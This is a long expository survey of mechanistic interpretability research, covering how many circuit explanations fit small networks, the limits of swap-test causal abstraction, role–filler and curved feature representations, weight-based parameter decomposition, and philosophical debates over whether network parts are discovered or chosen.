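In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such criteria single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the interpretations of its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

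A single neuron can have several interpretations because its activation can take more than two values. Suppose the activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. An analyst who counts 1 and 2 as "on" will interpret the neuron as an OR gate, and one who counts only 2 as "on" will interpret it as an AND gate.

Those interpretations only had to fit the activations, not pass the swap test. In a separate search, Méloux and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that matched the variables of two XOR algorithms. They found 159 alignments that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm. This smaller number is the better measure of what interventions do not rule out.

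As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments that passed the swap test rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such alignment.

These counts probably overstate how much the explanations differ, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection. XOR also has just four input combinations, so few swaps could expose a wrong explanation. Consistent with this, networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped at about four gates. Yet in a network with a harder task, distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation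 did not narrow the options to one.

### When the alignment map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the swap test is empty if φ may be arbitrarily complex. Their theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
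- The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that solves the task passes the test for some φ, as long as the swapped values are ones that actual inputs can produce. No two inputs share an activation, so φ can act as a lookup table that identifies the input and returns the values the algorithm would compute for it. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the new values to an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The network only has to keep the inputs distinct and be able to produce each output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) regards the theorem as a stronger version of an old philosophical argument, which holds that claims about which computation a system implements are trivial.

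Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a text mentions two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with a complex φ, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. A high score on the swap test therefore does not show that a network has learned the algorithm. The interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues tested have the same weakness.

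The theorem guarantees that a suitable φ exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn φ from limited data or that a learned φ will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained φ on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Testing on new inputs can therefore show that a map fits only its training examples.

### Restricting the map

Another remedy is to restrict φ, for example to rotations. A rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable numbers, however many inputs there are, so it cannot serve as an unlimited lookup table. Passing the swap test is informative because a rotation can fail it.

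But the restriction is itself an assumption about how networks store information. If φ leaves the activation unchanged, the analyst assumes that each variable has its own neurons, and if φ is a rotation, that each has its own linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues show how much this can matter in a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and judges whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, the swap test worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, so an analyst might conclude that the variables are no longer there. With a complex φ, it worked almost perfectly in every layer.

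Results for rotations followed the language models' performance more closely as training progressed, which seems to favour linear storage. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but could not justify it formally. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a map as restricted as a rotation can learn part of the task.

*Parasite Features* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a linear map connects causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable the analyst is looking for. In one experiment with a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. The model could still have a genuine feature for number, stored non-linearly.

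### Units made of a role and a filler

A more demanding test is to predict the effect of combinations that the analyst did not use to find the parts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with parts that are not single directions. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" as the sum of one direction per word, it could not tell this sentence from "dogs chase cats". McCoy and colleagues therefore suppose that a network combines each word, or filler, with its position in the structure, or role:

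x = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here *f* is the vector for a filler and *r* is the vector for its role. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the table made by multiplying each number in *f* by each number in *r*. If f = (1, 2) and r = (3, 1), its rows are (3, 1) and (6, 2). The matrix *W* and offset *b* convert the sum of these tables into an activation.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to a network's activations, then ran the network with the formula's output in place of the real activations. In the language model GPT-OSS-20b, they replaced the activations for the task input in every layer. Across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and English, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

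They could also edit one pair at a time. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then usually behaved as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

A sparse autoencoder could represent each role–filler pair with its own latent, because W(f ⊗ r) is a single direction. In lists of up to six letters, 26 letters and 21 positions (counted from both ends) give 546 such directions, all of which the formula builds from 47 vectors. Both accounts can fit the pairs in the data equally well, so McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs, such as C in third place, when they fitted the formula. If each pair had an unrelated direction, the other pairs would give no information about the missing ones,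 and the best strategy for a list with *n* missing pairs would be to guess the order of those letters. That guess succeeds with probability 1/n!, or one time in six when *n* is 3.

In most of the networks, the formula did much better than this on lists and sentences with several missing pairs. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and a small transformer trained to interleave letters. These results are good evidence against a decomposition in which every pair is an independent unit, and reconstruction alone could not have provided that evidence. They also mean that a search for single directions may find the products without finding the roles and fillers that generate them.

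The analyst still has to propose the roles, and passing the test does not show that the network uses exactly those roles. Positions counted from both ends can reproduce positions counted from the left, so a network that uses only positions from the left would pass with either set of roles. Several other schemes for combining vectors are also special cases of the formula, and McCoy and colleagues do not try to determine which one a network uses.

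### Circles and curves

Some features need several dimensions even without roles. To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its curve of character counts, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the subspace containing the curve. This greatly harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, they also subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for another count. Making this change in just six dimensions altered whether the model broke the line.

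The same count can also be described by ten latents from a large dictionary. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and usually two are active at once. Together they trace nearly the same curve. Gurnee and colleagues accept both descriptions. The curve makes the computation easier to follow, but it takes a lot of work to find and may not be available for concepts that are harder to measure than a count. Replacing the contents of the whole subspace cannot distinguish between the two descriptions, because the latents and the curve lie in the same six dimensions.

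More detailed interventions can test whether a whole curve matters. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along fitted curves match distances between the model's output distributions. For the days of the week, steering along such a curve changed the output smoothly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that whether the output changed smoothly depended on where they intervened. It did when they steered near the end of Llama-3.1-8B, but when they steered at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between.

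Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave more like seven separate states than like positions on a continuous ring. On a continuous ring, a point between Wednesday and Thursday might mean late on Wednesday, but steering up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large changes off the circle moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days moved activations towards the centre of the circle, not along the arc between the days. The conclusion may not apply to quantities that vary continuously, such as colour.

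A model therefore doesn't necessarily use every shape that an analyst can see in its activations. Llama-3.1-8B has a circle of months, but for this arithmetic it relies on other circles, with periods suited to base 10. The case for looking beyond single directions is still strong. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which studied how models represent their predictions in numerical tasks, also found that purely linear descriptions of concepts were often inadequate.

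### How far interventions narrow the choice

The patching formula contains *R* only in the combination RRᵀ. If *Q* rotates the directions within the chosen subspace, then

(RQ)(RQ)ᵀ = RQQᵀRᵀ = RRᵀ

so every patch has exactly the same effect. For the months task, Feucht and colleagues used subspaces of eight dimensions. Their patches are evidence for those subspaces, but not for any particular set of eight directions inside them.

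An analyst needs interventions that affect only part of a subspace to divide it further. Feucht and colleagues found that the 28 addition neurons fall into groups, each writing to a circle with one period. When they ablated only the two neurons with period 2, which track whether the sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. A dictionary that mixed parity with the rest of the sum would describe this effect less simply. But each circle with a longer period lies in a plane, and these experiments give no reason to prefer one pair of axes for that plane over another.

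Interventions rule out many decompositions that reconstruction allows, especially when the map is simple, the test inputs are new and the rival accounts predict different answers. They cannot distinguish between descriptions that predict the same result for every intervention tried. Weinberg's test of the deuteron has a similar limit, because it rules out a mainly elementary deuteron but does not determine exactly how much of the deuteron is elementary.

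## Dividing the weights instead of the activations

A network's weights determine how it computes its activations. An analyst who finds a latent for French text still doesn't know which weights produce it or what later weights do with it. Since 2025, some researchers have therefore tried to divide the weights instead of the activations, an approach they call parameter decomposition.

The weights of a network form one long vector with no evident division into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method for dividing them. Braun and colleagues note that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is accurate but needlessly long. In their example, a network has learned that the sky is blue. The weights storing this fact may be scattered over several layers, but together they form a single vector in the space of all weights. Changing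 the weights along this vector changes the output when the network uses the fact, while removing the vector has no effect on other inputs. Parts that behave this way are called mechanisms, and the method assumes that a network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input.

### Sums of rank-one pieces

Current methods write each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple matrices plus a remainder:

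W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix, here called a piece. It adds the direction *u* to the output, scaled by how far an activation *x* points along the direction *v*. The weight matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Many different sums give the same matrix, so the pieces need to meet further requirements. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, list four:

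- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any input.
- Removing unneeded pieces, in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

To test removal, they train a separate network to predict how important each piece is on each token. This importance, *g*, runs from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). They then multiply each piece by

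m = g + (1 − g)r

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. A necessary piece always keeps its full strength, while an unneeded one can have any strength from zero to full. The remainder Δ counts as unneeded on every input.

A small example shows why the test must cover every combination of removals. Take a layer that passes on an activation of two numbers unchanged, and three feature directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ at 120 degrees to one another. The pieces d₁d₁ᵀ, d₂d₂ᵀ and d₃d₃ᵀ add up to 1.5 times the correct matrix, so Δ must subtract the excess. If the input lies along d₁, the first piece alone gives the correct output, so these pieces would pass a test that removed everything else at once. But they fail when every combination is tested, because removing only Δ makes the output 1.5 times as large as it should be.

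Two pieces along perpendicular directions pass the stricter test, although most inputs need both. Any other perpendicular pair also passes. Like patching, the test therefore identifies a two-dimensional operation but not how to divide it into two pieces.

The training loss has five terms, which Bushnaq and colleagues weighted as follows:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging removals found | 0.5 |
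| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random removals | 0.5 |
| Importance | Needing many pieces for a token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Needing the same piece for many tokens | 0.0001 |
| Remainder | A large Δ | 10,000,000 |

The frequency term is there because a rank-one piece is not necessarily simple. It can be used for two unrelated computations that rarely occur together. The frequency penalty grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece is needed, so two specialised pieces receive a smaller total penalty than one piece used for both.

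### From attributions to adversaries

The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, represented every part as a vector as long as the network's entire list of weights, which used a great deal of memory. Braun and colleagues estimated each part's importance from gradients, kept the *k* most important parts, and trained them to reproduce the output. The results depended heavily on *k*, which an analyst would not normally know in advance.

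In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) switched to rank-one pieces, learned their importances, and tested them by removing some at random. But random sampling can miss the worst combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, some removals made the output worse than random. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging removals.

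### Networks with known mechanisms

Researchers first tested these methods on small networks for which they expected to know the right answer. In the toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions, each feature has its own column of weights. The attribution-based method found these columns but made them about 10% too short. The stochastic method recovered their directions almost perfectly and their lengths to within about 1%, and did equally well with 40 features in 10 dimensions.

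When Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey inserted a layer that passes the two-dimensional activation through unchanged, the attribution-based method failed. The stochastic method found five pieces for the features and two for the new layer, and left the spare pieces close to zero.

Another network used 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). Both methods divided its input matrix into 100 parts, one per function. The attribution-based method also divided the output matrix into 100 parts, but the stochastic method divided it into 50 pieces that were always needed together, so they were in effect one 50-dimensional part. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say they were unsure which answer was right. They now favour the single part because the stochastic decomposition reproduces the network's computations more cleanly, and they attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of *k*.

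So for the output matrix, this was not really a test against a known mechanism. The stochastic method also split the matrix into roughly one part per feature when the importance penalty was set too high, but the reconstruction became worse. The evidence therefore favours the single part, if accurate reconstruction is the standard.

The stochastic method also recovered functions computed by neurons in two or three different layers, although these results varied with the random seed.

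In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the token after it. The method recovered the two expected steps. It found one piece in each of five attention matrices and 11 in the sixth, which has to carry the identity of the copied token. They caution that the true mechanism is hard to establish even in a transformer this small.

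Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Suppressing one or two pieces made the model much less likely to name the right sport. But with so little data, most pieces are unused, and training can make them perform computations that the original model never did. They tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time, so that no piece could rely on the others.

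### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 pieces for 24 weight matrices. About 10,000 were still in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 per token.

Together, the pieces almost reproduce the model. Their prediction loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the pieces predicted to matter on each token raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

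The decomposition only partly meets the requirement about removals. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations of removals, the model's predictions had a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions (identical predictions have a divergence of zero). After 320 steps the divergence was 40.2, so removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces changes the predictions a great deal.

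Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, however. In superposition, inactive mechanisms add small errors that mostly cancel. An unrestricted search could remove only the mechanisms with negative errors and leave the positive errors to add up, so it would reject a good decomposition. They limit this problem by applying the same removals to many texts when they evaluate the pieces. They do not have a general rule for how much robustness is enough, but suggest basing it on the removals an analyst might realistically make.

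### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the pieces with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. With the usual training for each method, the pieces gave better predictions for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained both to reproduce the model's final output. Replacing all four MLP layers with the best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for the pieces.

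Those transcoders had received the original model's activations. When transcoders trained in this way received activations containing errors from earlier replacements, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. With the pieces, the increase was still between 0.32 and 0.42. This suggests that the transcoders had partly adapted to their training conditions instead of learning what each layer does. But the pieces had an advantage, because their training exposes them to many kinds of partial removal.

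### Splitting and agreement between runs

Larger dictionaries often split the latents of SAEs and transcoders into narrower ones. To test whether the pieces of the weights also split, Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions with between half and four times the original number of pieces. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000. The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size.

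They also found that 57% of latents in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with only 2.7% of pieces in the smallest weight decomposition. The second figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because pieces from different runs often have no close match at all. The stable number of pieces is better evidence, but the pieces themselves may still differ.

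In fact, they vary considerably from seed to seed. For each part in one run, Bushnaq and colleagues found the most similar part in another and averaged the similarities:

| Parts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Directions that pieces write (*u*) | 0.48 |
| Directions that pieces read (*v*) | 0.52 |
| Whole pieces (uvᵀ) | 0.28 |
| Transcoder latents, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Transcoder latents, trained on the final output | 0.44 |

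Whole pieces score low partly because their similarity is the product of the similarities of *u* and *v*, so two pieces whose directions each match at 0.7 score only 0.49. All the scores for trained pieces are well above those for untrained ones, which are about 0.13 for either direction and 0.01 for whole pieces, so the runs share some structure. But by this measure the weight decomposition is less reproducible than ordinary transcoders.

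Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have "an entire space of optimal parameter components" instead of one correct set. They would rather have components that accurately describe the computation than components that recur in every run.

### Attention, circuits and an edit by hand

The pieces are more informative about attention, where the heads, the architecture's own units, often perform a function jointly. In the second attention layer, one head focused most strongly on the previous token, but several others also attended to it. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a piece in the query matrix and another in the key matrix, both spread over several heads. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable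 effect.

The same query piece also works with a different key piece, which responds to punctuation and other boundaries in the text. One head can therefore take part in several operations, each of which may span several heads. The experiments support dividing attention by operation, although another set of pieces might describe the same operations equally well.

The number of pieces in a circuit depends on the test used to identify them. To predict the closing bracket after an opening angle bracket and "u, v", the model needed only 14 pieces when all the others were removed together, but 158 under adversarial removals. The simpler test wrongly indicated that the outputs of one attention layer were unnecessary. Removing the corresponding pieces from the original model cut the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015.

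Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons and replaced the direction it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects than the hand edit, while fine-tuning on 10 had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. They call the example "cherry picked". Five other pieces in the same matrix also responded to emoticons. The edit shows that the piece reads a useful signal, but not that it is the model's only unit for emoticons.

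### Attempts on larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the adversarial method to one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They showed a language model four texts that activate a piece and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For the adversarial method's pieces, it succeeded 37% of the time in GPT-2 small, 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B.

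Their own method learns SAE-like latents alongside the pieces and uses each latent to switch one piece on or off. It scored 68%, 62% and 57%. Removing its pieces also affected the intended features more selectively than removing random pieces, whereas the adversarial method's pieces were no more selective than random ones.

These results cast doubt on whether the adversarial method works in larger models, but they are not conclusive. The method needs careful tuning for each model, and Cao and colleagues measured selectivity by the effect on SAE latents, which probably favours a method built around similar latents.

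### What the analyst still chooses

Parameter decomposition stays within the original model's architecture, since any combination of pieces is a set of weights the model could have had. A transcoder may perform computations that the original layer could not. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argue that their approach assumes less about how a network computes, though the analyst still has to make several choices.

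Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey chose the rank-one form largely to save memory, and note that a piece could instead extend across every layer. The analyst also has to weight the terms of the loss. If the importance penalty is too low, the model appears to need too many pieces at once, and if it is too high, reconstruction gets worse. The results also depend on the choice of data, because the method can treat a mechanism as unneeded if no text in the sample uses it.

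Since a mechanism may involve several matrices, the analyst then has to group the pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues merge groups when this shortens a description of which ones are needed, with a setting α that penalises large groups. For two equally common pieces, merging shortens the description if

α < (q / (1 − q)) × (log₂ k)/2

where *q* is the chance that one is needed when the other is, and *k* is the number of groups. With 10,000 groups and α = 1, two pieces merge if *q* is above about 13%. With α = 10, the threshold is about 60%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and mostly analysed the pieces without grouping them.

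They also had to decide which description should be short. Their loss favours a short list of the weights needed for each input, but they ultimately want a short account of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. They have no general measure of how simple a computation is, and regard the current loss as a substitute.

If parts meet all four requirements, Bushnaq and colleagues consider them strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms. But they concede in a footnote that one would "first need to accept philosophically that such mechanisms can be said to exist" outside toy networks.

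### One question or two

In the toy model of superposition, dividing the weights and dividing the activations both give one part for each of the five features. The results differ for the layer that passes activations on unchanged. Its activations still contain five features, but its weights apply the same operation to all of them, so the weight decomposition has a single two-dimensional part. This decomposition and an SAE with five latents could both be right, because the SAE describes what the layer represents and the decomposition describes what it does.

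Cao and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 small, where a piece that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox feeds into another associated with news in general. The pieces describe this step, while SAE latents can describe the information before and after it.

The two approaches still overlap. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder can count as a kind of parameter decomposition, since each of its latents also reads one direction and writes another. Their own method pairs every piece with a latent, so the pairing cannot be evidence that features and mechanisms correspond one to one. Separately trained SAEs provide better evidence. In all three models, the pieces and the SAE latents they affected most had more similar meanings than random pairs did, though the effect was small in Gemma-2-2B.

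Dividing the weights could help decide which latents matter. If a larger dictionary splits a latent in two, an analyst could check whether later weights act on the two differently. The answer might depend on the training run, because the pieces of the weights are not yet consistent across seeds.

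## Whether parts are discovered or chosen: the philosophical positions

Analyses of the same network can produce different parts when the seed, the dictionary size or the method changes. Someone who thinks the network has a definite set of parts can attribute the differences to the methods, while someone who doubts it can reply that no single set exists. Both can accept every experimental result so far and still disagree about what makes a part real and whether more than one list of parts can be correct.

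### Realism

Realists hold that a network has natural divisions, which a good method would find. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025) expresses this aim with a metaphor from Plato, asking how best to carve a network "at its joints". It describes a cycle in which researchers divide the network into components, form hypotheses about what each component does, and test them. If two ways of describing a component give different answers, the researchers improve the division or the hypotheses.

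The best argument for realism is that networks sometimes contain methods nobody expected. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. People might use ordinary carrying, but the network used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. Analysts who merely projected their own concepts onto networks would be unlikely to find a method that none of them had in mind.

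Realists can also explain why analyses disagree. On their view, each dictionary is a poor description of the same thing, because current methods have known faults. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, its prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Other researchers found that a linear formula can predict much of an SAE's error from the activation, so the SAE misses structure that is really there. SAEs trained on general text usually lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have them.

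*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts that a network may implement one particular algorithm but points out that a realist who wants to recover it needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. A preference for simple explanations doesn't always rule them out. Missing data isn't always the problem, either. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight of their small XOR network and could run every input, yet 159 alignments passed the swap test.

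A realist can answer that the swap test only partly defines what it means to implement an algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues suggest looking for a better definition in theories of why networks generalise, since interpretability is meant to explain the structure that lets a network handle new inputs. They acknowledge that none of these theories has yet produced objects that analysts can easily use. Without a better definition, realists cannot say exactly what a better method would find.

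### Doubts from a researcher who trained SAEs

Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, criticised a specific form of realism in his essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepted that networks represent some things as directions. The strong hypothesis adds that the whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model.

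Smith objects that a direction can have a clear role without a meaning of this kind. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a variable to count the repetitions. The variable corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so nobody could understand it without understanding the program. If a network contains similar variables, an analyst who looks only at which texts activate a latent will probably misinterpret them.

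He also argues that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose the chess program AlphaZero chooses a move because a search 200 moves deep gave that move a higher expected value. The program must represent its choice somewhere, but it may not represent the reasons. Naming a feature can also postpone an explanation. Saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" leaves open whether the feature detects the alphabet or something harder to explain, such as grammar.

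In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have been a better title. He argued that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He now considers SAEs useful for exploration and as approximations, but not as a way to find a model's true variables.

These arguments count against a complete catalogue of features, but not against realism in general. Smith himself suggests that circuits may come first and that features may be a by-product of them. If so, a realist could look for natural divisions in the circuits. The AlphaZero example is also less direct than it looks, because the search is a program that engineers wrote around a network. Smith says he would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights.

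He says that a structure would count against the strong hypothesis if it clearly served a function but could not be described in terms of directions. He thinks that circular representations, such as those for the days of the week, already refute the version in which every feature is one-dimensional. Peng and colleagues disagree. They show that ordinary atoms can produce curved shapes if the atoms' strengths are correlated, so a curve in the activations is not enough to refute the hypothesis. They also recovered the curves for dates and colours from small groups of latents.

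### Pluralism

Williams and colleagues reject what they call the One True Decomposition, an assumption in the metaphor of joints. They draw on work by Carl Craver and other philosophers on mechanisms in biology. One scientist may treat the firing of a neuron as a single step in a larger process, while another explains it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts describe mechanisms, and the one with smaller parts is not more real.

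If networks are similar, one latent for base64 text and three narrower latents can both describe the same network correctly at different levels, so feature splitting is not a failure. An analyst would choose between them according to the task, such as controlling the model's outputs, understanding how it generalises or detecting deception.

But levels explain only some of the disagreement. Ion channels are parts of a neuron, whereas the "Einstein" latent that Leask and colleagues decomposed shares components with several broader latents. Two pairs of axes for the same plane don't differ in level. Williams and colleagues can answer with explanatory pluralism, the broader idea that science often needs several models that cut across each other. For example, a map of a country's river basins and a map of its languages can both be accurate, although neither is a finer version of the other.

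This reply makes it harder to say which decompositions a pluralist would reject. Williams and colleagues propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, a pluralist can't accept two dictionaries that lead to opposite predictions about whether a model will deceive its user, because a difference in purpose cannot make both right. But a pluralist can accept both if they lead to the same prediction for every intervention.

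Pluralism is therefore closer to realism than it may seem. A pluralist denies that only one list of parts is correct, but can still believe that the parts are real. A biologist can believe that cells and organs are both real, and an analyst can believe the same of broad and narrow features.

### Quine's ontological relativity

In the 1960s, the American philosopher W. V. Quine defended a more radical view, which he called ontological relativity. He argued that asking which objects a theory refers to makes sense only relative to some background language.

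The encyclopedia article *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* describes Quine's best-known example, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears. The word might refer to rabbits, or to short stages in a rabbit's life. To decide, the linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same one as that, but would first have to work out which words in the language mean "the same". The linguist can keep either reading by translating those words differently. Quine concluded that many translations would fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet contradict each other.

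Researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether two SAEs have found "the same" latent. For example, the share of latents that Paulo and Belrose found in both of two runs depends on how similar two latents had to be to count as a match. Quine's view implies that a network has no particular parts until someone specifies what counts as one part and what counts as the same part again. An invertible change to the activations, combined with a change to the weights that cancels it, corresponds to a rival translation. The network's behaviour could not show that either version was the correct one.

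The argument works only where the cancellation is complete, as it is for rotations of the residual stream but not for rotations of the neurons inside an MLP. Two SAEs also usually have different reconstruction errors, so evidence can favour one of them. If Quine was right, ordinary objects such as rabbits are also relative to a language, and most realists would be satisfied if features were as real as those objects.

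### Instrumentalism

Instrumentalists treat a decomposition as a tool for prediction and make no further claim about it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) explicitly adopt this position in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* and support it with an experiment.

They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string ")(" passes the first rule and fails the second, but no such string appeared in training. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. When tested on strings like ")(", some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule, while a small group looked only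 at the first bracket.

Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention to ordinary strings. In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from all others. These models usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. But when the researchers ablated the heads, they found that some kinds had been suppressing the nesting rule. In a second experiment, 79 models turned English statements into questions. A similar attention pattern predicted which rule a model would follow, even though ablation left the model's behaviour on new sentences unchanged.

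An internal pattern can reliably predict what a model will do without being part of how the model does it. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know how the model will behave. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made a related choice for practical reasons, moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it can measure progress (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it was being evaluated, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. A researcher can follow this strategy and still believe that networks have real parts.

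A sign that isn't a cause may stop working without warning. The heads and rules that Li and colleagues studied presumably occur together because similar training produces both, and a different training procedure could produce one without the other. Joshi and colleagues add that pragmatism without discipline can become an excuse for vagueness if researchers report success on easy tasks and avoid asking whether their results generalise.

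Instrumentalists can reply that their test is hard, since Li and colleagues predicted behaviour on a kind of input the models had never seen. Causal findings did not transfer well either, as the effect of ablating a head on ordinary strings correlated only weakly with its effect on unfamiliar ones.

The experiment is good evidence that prediction does not require knowing the true mechanism. It is weaker evidence that parts are only tools, because the attention patterns were measured facts about the models. The researchers didn't need to claim that these patterns carried out the rule. They did, however, need a large group of models trained on one task, which the developer of a single large language model doesn't have.

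### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a position between realism and instrumentalism on whether beliefs are real. He began with a picture of 900 dots that form five black bars, with some of the dots printed in the wrong colour. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, one can instead send the rule for the bars and a list of the nine exceptions. Each exception takes about 10 bits, so the whole message needs little more than 90 bits.

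Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has found that description. If 25% of the dots in an image of bars are wrong, listing the exceptions would take about 2,250 bits, but an efficient code takes only about 730. That is shorter than the dot-by-dot description, so the bars are still a real pattern. If half the dots are wrong, knowing about the bars doesn't shorten the description.

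Several patterns in the same data can pass this test. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and expects few. Both make money, and neither can show that the other's pattern is an illusion. Small and large dictionaries for the same model are similar to these two patterns. Both can describe an activation in far fewer bits than the full list of numbers, but they leave different amounts of error.

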